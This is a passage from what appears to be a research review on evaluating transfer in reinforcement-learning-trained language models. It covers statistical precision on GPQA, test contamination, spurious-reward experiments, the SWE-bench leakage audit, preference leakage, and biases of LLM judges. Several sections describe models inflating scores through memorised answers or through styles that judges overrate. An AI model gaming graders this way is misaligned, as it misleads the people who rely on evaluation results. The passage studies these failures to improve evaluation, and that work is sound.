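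A higher score may also reflect better-formatted answers, as in the jump on MMLU-Pro that Hou and colleagues saw after training on mathematics alone. Leaked test questions can raise scores too.

### A flat score as evidence against transfer

Defenders of stand-in tests can accept these objections and argue more modestly that a model that reasons better about chemistry should at least choose more correct answers on a chemistry exam. If training on mathematics leaves the exam score unchanged, it is hard to believe that the training improved the model's chemistry research. On this view, a higher score is necessary but not sufficient for transfer, and the test is worth running because it can provide evidence against transfer.

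Such tests do produce negative results. *Breaking Barriers* reports two studies of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. One compared released models with their base models, and the other trained models on a single domain. In both, performance improved substantially on tasks similar to the training data, but gains on other tasks were inconsistent and could vanish when the reasoning followed a different pattern.

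The defense works only if a real improvement would raise the score on the stand-in test. Research on pruning, which shrinks a model by removing some of its weights, gives a reason to doubt this. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) compares how much pruning damages different kinds of answer, measured as a share of the accuracy each could lose. The loss was 0.21 when models produced their own answers and 0.05 when they chose among options. If gains behave like losses, which the study did not test, a model could become noticeably better at producing answers while its multiple-choice score hardly changed.

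Open-ended work can also improve in ways that science exams don't test. A model might learn to raise the main objection to its own plan without any change in its GPQA score. In one of the controlled training studies discussed later, GPQA scores and judged chat scores diverged.

### How small a gain GPQA can detect

A flat score is informative only if the test is precise enough to detect the gain in question. With 198 questions, GPQA Diamond is a small test. If p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions, the standard error is

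SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a model that answers 43% of the 198 questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.43 × 0.57 / 198) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 50%. A different set of 198 similar questions could easily have produced a score several points higher or lower. Epoch AI published a standard error of 3.2 points for DeepSeek-R1's score of 71.7%, which agrees with the formula.

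The difference between two models' scores includes the error in both. If the scores are independent and both near 43%, the standard error of the difference is √2 × 3.5, or about 5 points, so a gain must be nearly 10 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. The 8.9-point gain that Ren and colleagues got from the arithmetic game falls slightly short of that threshold. The game's 4.7-point advantage over short mathematics solutions is less than one standard error.

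Researchers can measure the difference between the two models more precisely by comparing them question by question, since both take the same test. Suppose training turns 18 wrong answers into right ones and 8 right answers into wrong ones. The net gain is 10 questions, or 5.1 points, and its standard error is √(18 + 8 − 10²/198) / 198, about 2.5 points. This gain is roughly at the edge of significance, but it would not have counted as significant under the cruder method. Running each model several times also reduces the randomness in its answers, but it can't make up for having only 198 questions.

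Models that already score near the top have little room to improve. A model with 189 correct answers can gain at most 9 more, or 4.5 points. A frontier model's GPQA score could therefore stay flat even if its scientific reasoning improved a great deal, and the defenders' argument no longer applies. That argument works best for models of middling ability that gain 10 points or more.

### Turning open-ended prompts into choices

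Developers can also use multiple choice to train models on open-ended tasks. In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) took about 20,000 prompts from existing preference data, each with one preferred and one rejected response. They showed a model both responses in random order and asked which was better. A program gave a reward of 1 if the model chose the preferred response and 0 if it didn't.

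The answer key records which of two stories somebody earlier preferred. The program can check with complete reliability whether a choice matches the key, but this doesn't establish whether either story is good.

Training on choices alone made the models' own responses very short. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a reward model, which they applied to a small sample of prompts and gave a low weight. With the combined method, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 40.76 on seven benchmarks, compared with 37.47 for ordinary training with the reward model. The advantage was 2.30 points for a smaller reasoning model and 0.50 for a model without built-in reasoning.

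The experiment is relevant to whether learning to recognize good responses helps a model produce them, because the models mostly practised choosing between responses and then scored higher for writing them. Zhang and colleagues also trained the 14-billion-parameter model directly to favor the preferred responses in the same data. It averaged only 33.77, so they concluded that the extra preference labels could not explain the gain. But that comparison left out the reward model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of practising choices.

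Nearly half of the 3.29-point advantage comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, where the win rate rose from 28.78% to 39.41%, and most of the other benchmarks also use LLM judges. If those judges' preferences match the ones recorded in the labels, a model that learns to predict the labels also learns what the judges rate highly. The responses were about as long as the comparison model's, so length probably doesn't explain the advantage, but other shared preferences could. The experiment also doesn't test whether reasoning learned from mathematics carries over to writing, because the training questions asked which piece of writing somebody had preferred.

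## Contamination of the test

Contamination occurs when a model is exposed during training to the test items, their answers or the grader's preferences. It can raise scores on multiple-choice tests such as GPQA and on tests with an LLM judge, though in different ways.

| What the model met in training | Example | How it can raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| The item and its answer | A web page with a competition problem and its solution | The model recites the answer |
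| The item alone | A prompt from a public set of chat questions | The model has practised that exact request |
| Close variants of the item | The same problem with different numbers | The model repeats a practised method |
| The grader's preferences | Text by the language model that later acts as judge | The model writes in a style the judge favors |

Leaked grader preferences are a greater danger to an open-ended test than leaked prompts. The test has no answer key to leak, and a model that has seen an essay prompt before still has to write the essay. A memorized solution helps with one mathematics problem, but the same grader usually marks every open-ended prompt, so a layout the grader prefers can help on the whole test, including prompts written after the model's training ended.

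### How a leak imitates transfer

Subtracting the base model's score from the trained copy's may not remove the effect of contamination. Both learned from the same web pages, but training can change how much of the memorized material the copy reproduces.

Suppose 60 of the 200 questions in a law test leaked, with their answers, into a base model's training data. The model answers 24 of those 60 correctly and 42 of the other 140, for a score of 33%. A researcher then trains it on mathematics, which makes it more likely to give whatever answer it already favored. On the leaked questions, that is usually the memorized answer. The model now gets 54 of the 60 right and still gets 42 of the other 140, so its score rises to 48%. Because the researcher never trained it on law, the 15-point gain looks like transfer, although the model's legal reasoning has not improved. Scoring the leaked questions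 separately would expose the problem, but researchers seldom know which questions leaked.

A leak in the source test makes transfer look smaller than it is, because it inflates the gain in mathematics, and the Transferability Index divides by that gain.

### Random rewards that raised mathematics scores

Some real experiments have used random rewards, like copy B's in the earlier thought experiment. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, and changed only the rule for giving rewards. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

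| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss decided) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the Qwen gain to the model's habit of writing Python code in its solutions. Before the training, 65% of its solutions included code, although it couldn't run the code and just wrote what the output might be. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random or wrong rewards raised the share with code above 90%. Without the training, making the model begin every answer by saying it would use Python raised its score to 64.4%, so changing the prompt could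 produce about half of the gain from correct rewards.

Random rewards push as often in one direction as in the other, so they should cancel out. Shao and colleagues attribute the net effect to clipping, which limits how far one update can change the probability of a token (a word or piece of a word). The limit is proportional to the token's current probability. If it is 20%, a token at 0.5 can rise only to 0.6, while the limit for a token at 0.85 is 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability of 1. Clipping therefore holds back moderately likely tokens more than very likely ones, so random updates strengthen what the model already tends to write. When they turned clipping off, scores rose or fell by chance.

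### Was it memory?

A month later, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argued that the model was mainly retrieving memorized answers. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench released after the Qwen model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's figures fell to 0% and 2%. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, the base model that Hou and colleagues trained on mathematics, completed 21.2% of the MATH-500 problems.

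Wu and colleagues then wrote a program that generates new arithmetic expressions, and trained the model on 700 of them at a time. Since the answers were long decimals that the model almost never got exactly right, they gave partial credit:

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

where a is the model's answer, b the correct one and ε a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With correct rewards, the model came to outperform the best of 16 attempts by its starting version. Random rewards brought no reliable improvement, and rewarding bad answers made performance collapse.

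This experiment is less decisive than the truncated problems. Long arithmetic differs from MATH-500 in more than its age, so random rewards may have failed there because the model had no suitable behavior for them to reinforce. The 2024 and 2025 AIME tests make a closer comparison because they come from the same competition. In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, random and wrong rewards each added 10.2 points on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the training data of all the models, rewards other than those for correct answers changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Each test has 30 questions, so 4.5 points is little more than one question.

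Later work has complicated both explanations:

- Some of the gain was never there. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported starting scores well below the official ones. In quite a few cases the trained model did worse than the original model under a proper evaluation. Wu and colleagues likewise found that a chat template lowered the Qwen base model's score, and that much of the apparent gain only restored it.
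- Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked inside the Qwen model and support the memory account. Training with wrong rewards made the MATH-500 answers more probable to the model while making the full text less probable, a pattern that did not appear on LiveMathBench. By adjusting certain neurons, they could strengthen or suppress the effect. However, they classed questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of the conclusion. They also treated a test called MinervaMath as contaminated, although Wu and colleagues had found that the model could complete only 0.37% of its problems.
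- Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too, so contamination of Qwen can't be the whole explanation. They also calculated that clipping is too weak to provide a useful learning signal by itself. They cite another group, Oertell and colleagues, for whom random rewards did not consistently help at all.
- *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results depended sharply on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem accompanied the tokens. There was no problem in the input to remember, which suggests that the instruction brought out a general habit.

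In February 2026, Shao and colleagues revised their abstract to say that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models "that do not reflect genuine capability improvements". *Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, treats the cause of these gains as an open question but reports agreement that a test older than the model can make any reward look useful.

The difference between a habit and a memorized answer matters in a study of transfer because only the habit can help with new problems. A model can use both, which is one reason to compare it with a control copy trained on random rewards.

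### Leaks in leading commercial models

The models in these experiments are small, but larger ones also memorize tests. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model writes a fix, and hidden tests check it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes using GPT-5 to question three models from the leading developers of early 2026: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task to draw out what they remembered. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem report for some tasks. GPT-5 could see the fix, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

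GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible because the hidden tests required details missing from the problem reports. In one task, the model's reasoning included the required parameter and the approximate software version that introduced it.

OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks that had leaked, so the audit can't show how much contamination contributed to scores of around 80%. It did find serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, which Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also labels "Flawed", and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Leaks had been rarer in Pro, but OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimating that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken.

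### When the grader's preferences leak

Developers often train models on text that another language model wrote. If the judge is related to the model that wrote the text, it may favor the familiar style. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned a separate copy of a small base model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the fine-tuned models against one another on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

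Let W_ij be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i. The leakage score for a pair of models is

L = ½ × [(W_ii − M_i) / M_i + (W_jj − M_j) / M_j]

where M_i = (W_ii + W_ij) / 2 is student i's average win rate under the two judges, and M_j is the same for student j. If each student wins 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other, both averages are 50% and L is 20%.

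With GPT-4o and Gemini as the teachers and Mistral-7B as the base model, the score fell as the judge became less closely related to the model that wrote the training data:

| Relation of the judge to the writer of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

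The score also depended on the training method, and was 5.2% when the student learned from its teacher's choices between pairs of responses instead of imitating the teacher's text. For GPT-4o and Llama, the score was close to zero, so leakage doesn't affect every pair of models.

The formula measures how far two judges disagree in favor of their own students, but doesn't show which judge is closer to the truth. Style seems to explain a good part of the disagreement. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the responses to neutralize their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was smallest on mathematics and larger on subjective questions such as writing, the kind that matters for open-ended transfer.

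Fine-tuning a model on worked solutions to mathematics problems could therefore make the model's essays more attractive to a judge related to the writer of those solutions. RLVR doesn't train the model to imitate worked solutions, but it might bring out a style that the base model picked up from machine-written web pages. Li and colleagues did not test this.

Preferences can also leak from people. On the public website Chatbot Arena, users enter a prompt and vote for one of two anonymous responses. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three data mixtures that differed only in their share of Arena data. They tested the resulting models on Arena-Hard, whose prompts come from the site, using GPT-4o to judge their responses against those of a Llama model.

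| Share of Arena data | Arena-Hard win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues took the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting to Arena. Several of them worked at Cohere, a company with models on the site. But MMLU is a multiple-choice test and might not reflect a real improvement in conversation. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of practice on typical Arena prompts from the effect of learning what the graders like.

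Developers can adapt to graders even without training on their votes, by testing many versions of a model and publishing the best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. Singh and colleagues also submitted one model twice, and the two copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069. Luck can explain the difference, since the margins of error were about 20 points, but four other models ranked between the copies.

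### Is training on similar material cheating?

Developers can reasonably object that people also learn by working through similar problems. A law student who practises on past papers isn't cheating, and a model trained on Arena conversations may really have become better at answering the questions people ask there.

If the claim is only that a model is good at a task, a customer has no reason to care whether the ability came from practice on variants of that task, as long as it holds up on new requests. But such practice is direct training, so the improvement it brings isn't transfer, even if it is real. If the model is only reciting memorized answers, its score is evidence of neither ability nor transfer.

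It is hard to say how closely a test problem can resemble the training data before it contaminates the test. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when familiar problems contained different numbers, but stopped using code when the same problems were given a different story. The model had apparently learned more than a list of answers, but its method depended on familiar wording.

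### Remedies for open-ended prompts

Private test items prevent a model from reciting published answers, and they also work for open-ended prompts. But a prompt stops being private once an evaluator sends it to a developer's servers. Singh and colleagues point out that companies collect Arena prompts this way. OpenAI recommends tasks that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade, and acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources.

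Test items written after a model's training work well in mathematics, as AIME 2025 shows. Open-ended requests made after training are less certain to be new. In the Arena data that Singh and colleagues examined, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. A prompt about recent events may also test whether the model knows the news, unless the prompt includes the necessary facts.

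Altered items are easy to produce in mathematics, where a program can change the numbers and calculate the new answer. In a request for advice, a researcher could change the circumstances, such as by giving a shopkeeper debts instead of savings, and check whether the advice changes to match. A memorized response would fail this check, but someone has to decide how the advice should change.

New items don't rule out shortcuts. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, used generated puzzles, one of which asks for the longest increasing sequence of values that can be picked, in order, from a list. After training with rewards for the correct length, the model gave the length more accurately but remained poor at identifying the values. The researchers could also predict its answers quite well from simple features of the list, which they couldn't do before training.

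None of these remedies removes leaked preferences, because the new prompts still go to the same judge. Researchers can choose a judge from a different family than the models that wrote the training data, but companies rarely disclose which models they used. Li and colleagues found that leakage grew with the share of machine-written data, with no threshold below which it disappeared.

The researchers also tried to correct a GPT-4 judge's bias toward a related model. Using human verdicts as the standard, they measured how much more often the judge wrongly favored that model than it wrongly favored the model's rival. The gap was 17.8 percentage points at first. Different instructions and paraphrased responses did not reduce it, although removing style had lowered the leakage score in the other experiment. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples cut the gap to 7.3 points.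 An open-ended test therefore needs a check on its judge as well as new prompts.

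## What a language model judge measures

A researcher who uses an LLM judge to measure transfer needs to know what affects its scores besides quality, and whether training changes those influences.

### How a judge produces a score

Some judges grade one answer at a time, or simply pass or fail it. In AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, the two chat tests that DeepSeek used for R1, the judge compares pairs of answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, and Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, describe procedures with the same five steps:

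1. The model under test answers a fixed set of prompts. AlpacaEval has 805, chosen to represent what people asked an early chatbot demo. Arena-Hard has 500, which a language model picked from 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts for qualities such as specificity and complexity.
2. A fixed rival answers the same prompts. The rival is GPT-4 Turbo in AlpacaEval and an older GPT-4 in Arena-Hard.
3. The judge, by default GPT-4 Turbo, reads each prompt with both answers. In AlpacaEval it gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. In Arena-Hard it writes its own answer first and then gives one of five verdicts, as in DeepSeek's instructions.
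4. The evaluator guards against effects of order. AlpacaEval shows the two answers in random order, while Arena-Hard runs every comparison twice with the answers swapped, which makes 1,000 judgments per model.
5. A program turns the judgments into a win rate. AlpacaEval averages the probabilities. Arena-Hard fits a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates the strength of competitors from paired contests.

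### Correcting for length and layout

The original AlpacaEval score depended heavily on the length of answers. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, it won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers. When they asked for as much detail as possible, it won 64.3%.

They corrected for this with a regression that predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

P(win) = logistic(M + φ × tanh(d / s) + I)

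M is the difference in strength between the two models, and I adjusts for how hard the prompt is for the rival. In the middle term, d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is length's weight. Setting d to zero gives an estimate of how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's range narrowed to 41.9% to 51.6%.

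The correction for length is incomplete. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) shows that changing how long one model was told to write could still move its length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%.

Arena-Hard has an optional style control that also adjusts for markdown headers, bold text and lists. Asking Llama 3.1 70B for more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5 without the control, but lowered it from 41.7 to 39.8 with the control.

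Style control can also remove too much. A model may write more because it now answers an objection it used to miss, and the regression can't distinguish this from padding. Asking the same Llama model to use markdown barely raised its raw score (44.5 to 44.9) but cut its style-controlled score from 41.7 to 34.9. Unless the instruction also made the content worse, the control penalized the model for formatting that had barely helped it.

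### Agreement with people and agreement with the facts

Developers of judged tests often report how well their rankings match those of human voters. Length control raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. Such agreement is better evidence that a test can detect large differences than small ones, because errors on single prompts tend to average out when the models differ widely. The two copies compared in a study of transfer may differ only slightly. Even among 20 leading models of very different sizes and makers, Arena-Hard could confidently separate only 87.4% of the pairs.

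Judges agree with people much less often on single comparisons, especially in creative work. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 2,480 pairs of stories from a Reddit writing forum. The preferred story in each pair was the one with clearly more upvotes, despite being online for less time. The researchers balanced the pairs so that judges couldn't identify the preferred story by its length. The best general-purpose judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the preferred story 73% of the time, and small open models did so 56% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

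Reward models that Fein and colleagues trained on 43,827 older pairs from the same forum reached 78%. Some of that advantage may come from learning the preferences of the forum's users. The researchers also had language models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and ranked the stories with one of the trained reward models. When crowd workers compared the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked story for each prompt, they chose the highest-ranked one only 56.4% of the time.

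A judge can also match people's preferences and still be wrong about facts. JudgeBench tests for this with pairs of answers in which one is clearly correct and the other isn't. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) ran 50 downloadable judges on it and found an average accuracy of 51.6%, or 54.5% when each judge saw every pair in both orders. The judges included some very small models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that published accuracies range from near chance to about 80%.

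The same 50 judges did even worse on the adversarial part of LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the answer that looks better is the worse one. They agreed with the human labels 45.6% of the time, although their median on the easy part was 89%. Always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%. A small classifier trained on the judges' internal activations did better than their verdicts, scoring 84.6%, and 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features.

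A judge probably makes some errors because it can't solve the problem it is grading. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta et al., 2025) gave a small judge, Qwen3-4B, a reference answer written by a stronger model. The judge's accuracy at comparing pairs of answers to reasoning problems rose from 77.1% to 85.7%. This remedy is much weaker for advice or essays, where it is most needed, because a second model's answer is only one more opinion.

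### What else the judge responds to

The best-known bias of LLM judges is favoring an answer because it comes first or second, and it has almost disappeared in newer models. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) measured how many verdicts changed when they swapped the answers, beyond those that changed when they sent the same prompt again. The figure was 37% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21% for GPT-4o, the two older judges in the study, and at most 6% for five judges from 2026.

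Layout now affects judges' choices much more than the order of the answers does. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose markdown minus the share in which it chose prose, so a neutral judge scores 0. The paper measured length bias the same way, using answers expanded to almost three times their length.

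| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| Average of the five | +0.53 | +0.18 |

Two people who judged 30 of the pairs preferred markdown only 57% of the time on average, while every model judge except GPT-4o preferred it in 73% to 97% of those pairs. Markdown might be easier to read, which would make some preference for it reasonable, but probably not one as strong as most of the models showed.

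The newest judges remain sensitive to presentation. Lukassen and colleagues used pairs of correct answers to mathematics and science questions in which one answer was clearer than the other. The five 2026 judges picked the clearer answer 94% to 98% of the time. This fell to 77% to 84% after GPT-4 Turbo had padded one of the answers or rewritten it in an emotional tone. Part of the drop may be justified, since a rewrite can make a clear answer less clear. All five judges penalized padding, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded it, so padding the same answer could raise or lower its score depending on the judge.

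Labels giving an answer's date or source also affect verdicts. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) attached false labels to 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labeled as written in 2025 and the other in 1950, and 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. It chose the first answer 62% of the time when that answer was labeled as an expert's and the other as from an unknown source, and 44% of the time when those labels were swapped. The judges never mentioned the labels when they explained their verdicts, so reading a judge's explanations is a poor way to look for bias. A blind test has no such labels, but training could make a model sound more like an expert, which might also sway the judge.

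Evidence on whether judges favor their own developer's models is mixed. On Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo ranked GPT models slightly higher than human voters did and Claude models lower. Soumik found that judges choosing between Gemini and Claude answers did not consistently favor their own model family.

### How a constant bias becomes a false gain

A constant bias cancels out of the comparison only if the model's style stays the same. Let Q be the quality of a model's answers, Z some feature of their style, and b the number of points the judge adds for each unit of that feature. Then the score is S = Q + b × Z, and if b stays the same, the change in score is

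ΔS = ΔQ + b × ΔZ

Suppose a judge adds 10 points to every answer in markdown. If training raises the share of answers in markdown from 30% to 80%, the average score rises by 10 × 0.5 = 5 points even though quality hasn't changed. If a judge instead subtracts points for a style, as the newer judges do for padding, more of that style can hide a real improvement.

Style control is an attempt to estimate b and subtract the last term. It corrects only for features that someone has measured, so far mainly length and markdown, so it would not remove the effect of a more confident tone.

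### Why average accuracy is not enough

A judge's errors can also change in a way that no single b describes. Suppose 40% of a model's business plans are acceptable both before and after training on mathematics. The judge passes 90% of the acceptable plans each time. It wrongly passes 20% of the unacceptable ones before training and 35% afterwards, because they now read better. The pass rates are

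before: 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.48

after: 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.35 = 0.57

The score rises by 9 points, and the model is no better at writing business plans.

This is hard to detect from the judge's accuracy, which is about 84% before training and 75% afterwards. A cruder judge that always passes 75% of acceptable plans and 25% of unacceptable ones is only 75% accurate both before and after training, but its pass rate stays at 45%, correctly showing no change. For measuring transfer, it is more important that a judge's errors are stable than that its average accuracy is high.

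Statisticians have a standard correction for imperfect tests, which they developed for medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. People first label a sample of outputs as good or bad, which shows how often the judge is right about each kind. Let θ be the true share of good outputs, p the judge's pass rate, q₁ the share of good outputs it passes and q₀ the share of bad outputs it rejects. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, outputs that pass are either good ones passed correctly or bad ones passed by mistake:

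p = q₁ × θ + (1 − q₀) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. In the example, q₁ is 0.90, and q₀ is 0.80 before training and 0.65 afterwards. The result depends on which plans people labeled:

| Plans that people labeled | Estimate before | Estimate after | Apparent gain |
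|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw pass rate) | 48% | 57% | 9 points |
| Only plans from before training | 40% | 53% | 13 points |
| Plans from before and from after | 40% | 40% | 0 points |

Correcting both scores with the old error rates makes the false gain larger, because it divides the 9-point difference by a J of 0.7. The judge therefore needs separate validation on outputs from each copy of the model.

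Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that the judge treats good and bad outputs the same way in the labeled sample and in the test, and that assumption fails here. When it holds, their method works well even if the share of good outputs changes. On Chatbot Arena data, the method reduced the bias in the win rates of all six models they examined, using labels from a random tenth of the comparisons.

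Fiedler found a real case in which the assumption of shared error rates failed badly. He had judges mark Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to the biology questions of MMLU-Pro. Gemma was 4.8 points better according to the answer key, which gives the true scores. With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma appeared 12.7 points worse, and correcting both models' scores with shared error rates made it appear 33.0 points worse. J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. The two models come from different developers, so the mismatch may be larger than between two copies of one base model, but training that changes style could cause a smaller one.

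Using separate labels for each model removed the false certainty, but the judge was still too inaccurate for the estimate to be useful. The same formula gave a difference of −0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −63.5 to +52.8. Fiedler also tried PPI++, which adjusts the average of the human labels using the judge's scores and relies on the judge less when it is inaccurate. Its estimate put the right model ahead but overstated the gap, at 14.9 points.

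### How many human labels the correction needs

Labeling takes a lot of work even when the judge is decent. If the judge can score an unlimited number of outputs, the variance of the corrected estimate in Lee and colleagues' framework is approximately

Var(θ) = [(1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀) / m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁) / m₁] / J²

where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good outputs that people labeled. Suppose they label 200 business plans from each copy of the model, of which 80 are good and 120 bad. The 95% margin on the difference between the copies is then about 13 points either way. Ignoring the judge and comparing the 200 human labels from each copy directly gives a margin of about 10 points.

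The judge in this example therefore adds nothing to the human labels it needs. If a judge is equally accurate on good and bad outputs, it must be right more than about 85% of the time for the corrected scores to be more precise than the same number of human labels used alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons, and none was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, where judging was easier, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

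The labels come from people, who also make errors, so the correction moves the judge's score toward human opinion rather than ground truth.

### Reasoning judges, panels and rubrics

A better judge would need less correction. Studies of possible improvements mostly measure average accuracy or sensitivity to one cue, so they offer only indirect evidence about whether a judge's errors stay stable when training changes the style of the model being judged.

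Letting the judge reason before its verdict helps most when the comparison itself requires reasoning. Jayarao and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with and without thinking on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences. Thinking raised accuracy by 10.5 points on average, with gains of 19.0 points on reasoning problems, 18.7 on difficult chat, 3.5 on safety and 1.0 on ordinary chat. It also made the judge more resistant to padding, raising consistency from 73.9% to 83.5%. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on difficult chat and safety even with thinking.

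With stories, though, accuracy fell from 78% to 72% when Fein and colleagues trained some of their reward models to write out reasons before choosing. Those models had learned to imitate reasons written by GPT-4.1, so the quality of those reasons may partly explain the drop. Still, we can't assume that a judge that reasons well about mathematics will judge fiction better.

Panels combine the verdicts of several judges. On Arena-Hard, combining GPT-4 Turbo with Gemini 1.5 Pro raised the rank correlation with human voters to 96.5%, from 93.2% and 95.2% for the two judges separately, and reduced the bias toward GPT models. A panel helps when its members' errors differ. In Soumik's results, averaging the five judges would give a length bias of +0.18, because only some of them favor long answers, but a markdown bias of +0.53, because all five favor markdown.

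Other shared weaknesses may be harder to avoid. Lukassen and colleagues found that different judges tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts. After an emotional rewrite, the prompt accounted for 90% of the variation in whether LLM judges changed their verdicts. The study did not test panels, but this suggests that a second or third judge would often make the same mistake, so a unanimous panel would look more trustworthy than it was.

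Rubrics, which give the judge a list of criteria, work best when someone can specify good behavior in advance. In the Qwen3-4B experiments, a rubric raised accuracy on safety from 84.2% to 95.3%, a larger gain than thinking gave, because it was possible to list what a proper refusal contains. The rubric raised accuracy by 8.8 points on difficult chat and only 1.5 points on reasoning problems, and lowered it by 2 points on ordinary chat.

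Soumik got his best results by combining methods. He had each judge score five criteria and reason step by step, ran every comparison in both orders, and recorded a tie if the two verdicts differed. On 400 comparisons with human labels, this raised agreement by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were not statistically significant. The best combination of judge and method agreed with the human label 71.0% of the time.

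## Outputs that please the judge without being better

Training can make outputs more likely to have the features that a judge overrates. In extreme cases, the outputs score highly but are useless.

### What counts as judge-pleasing

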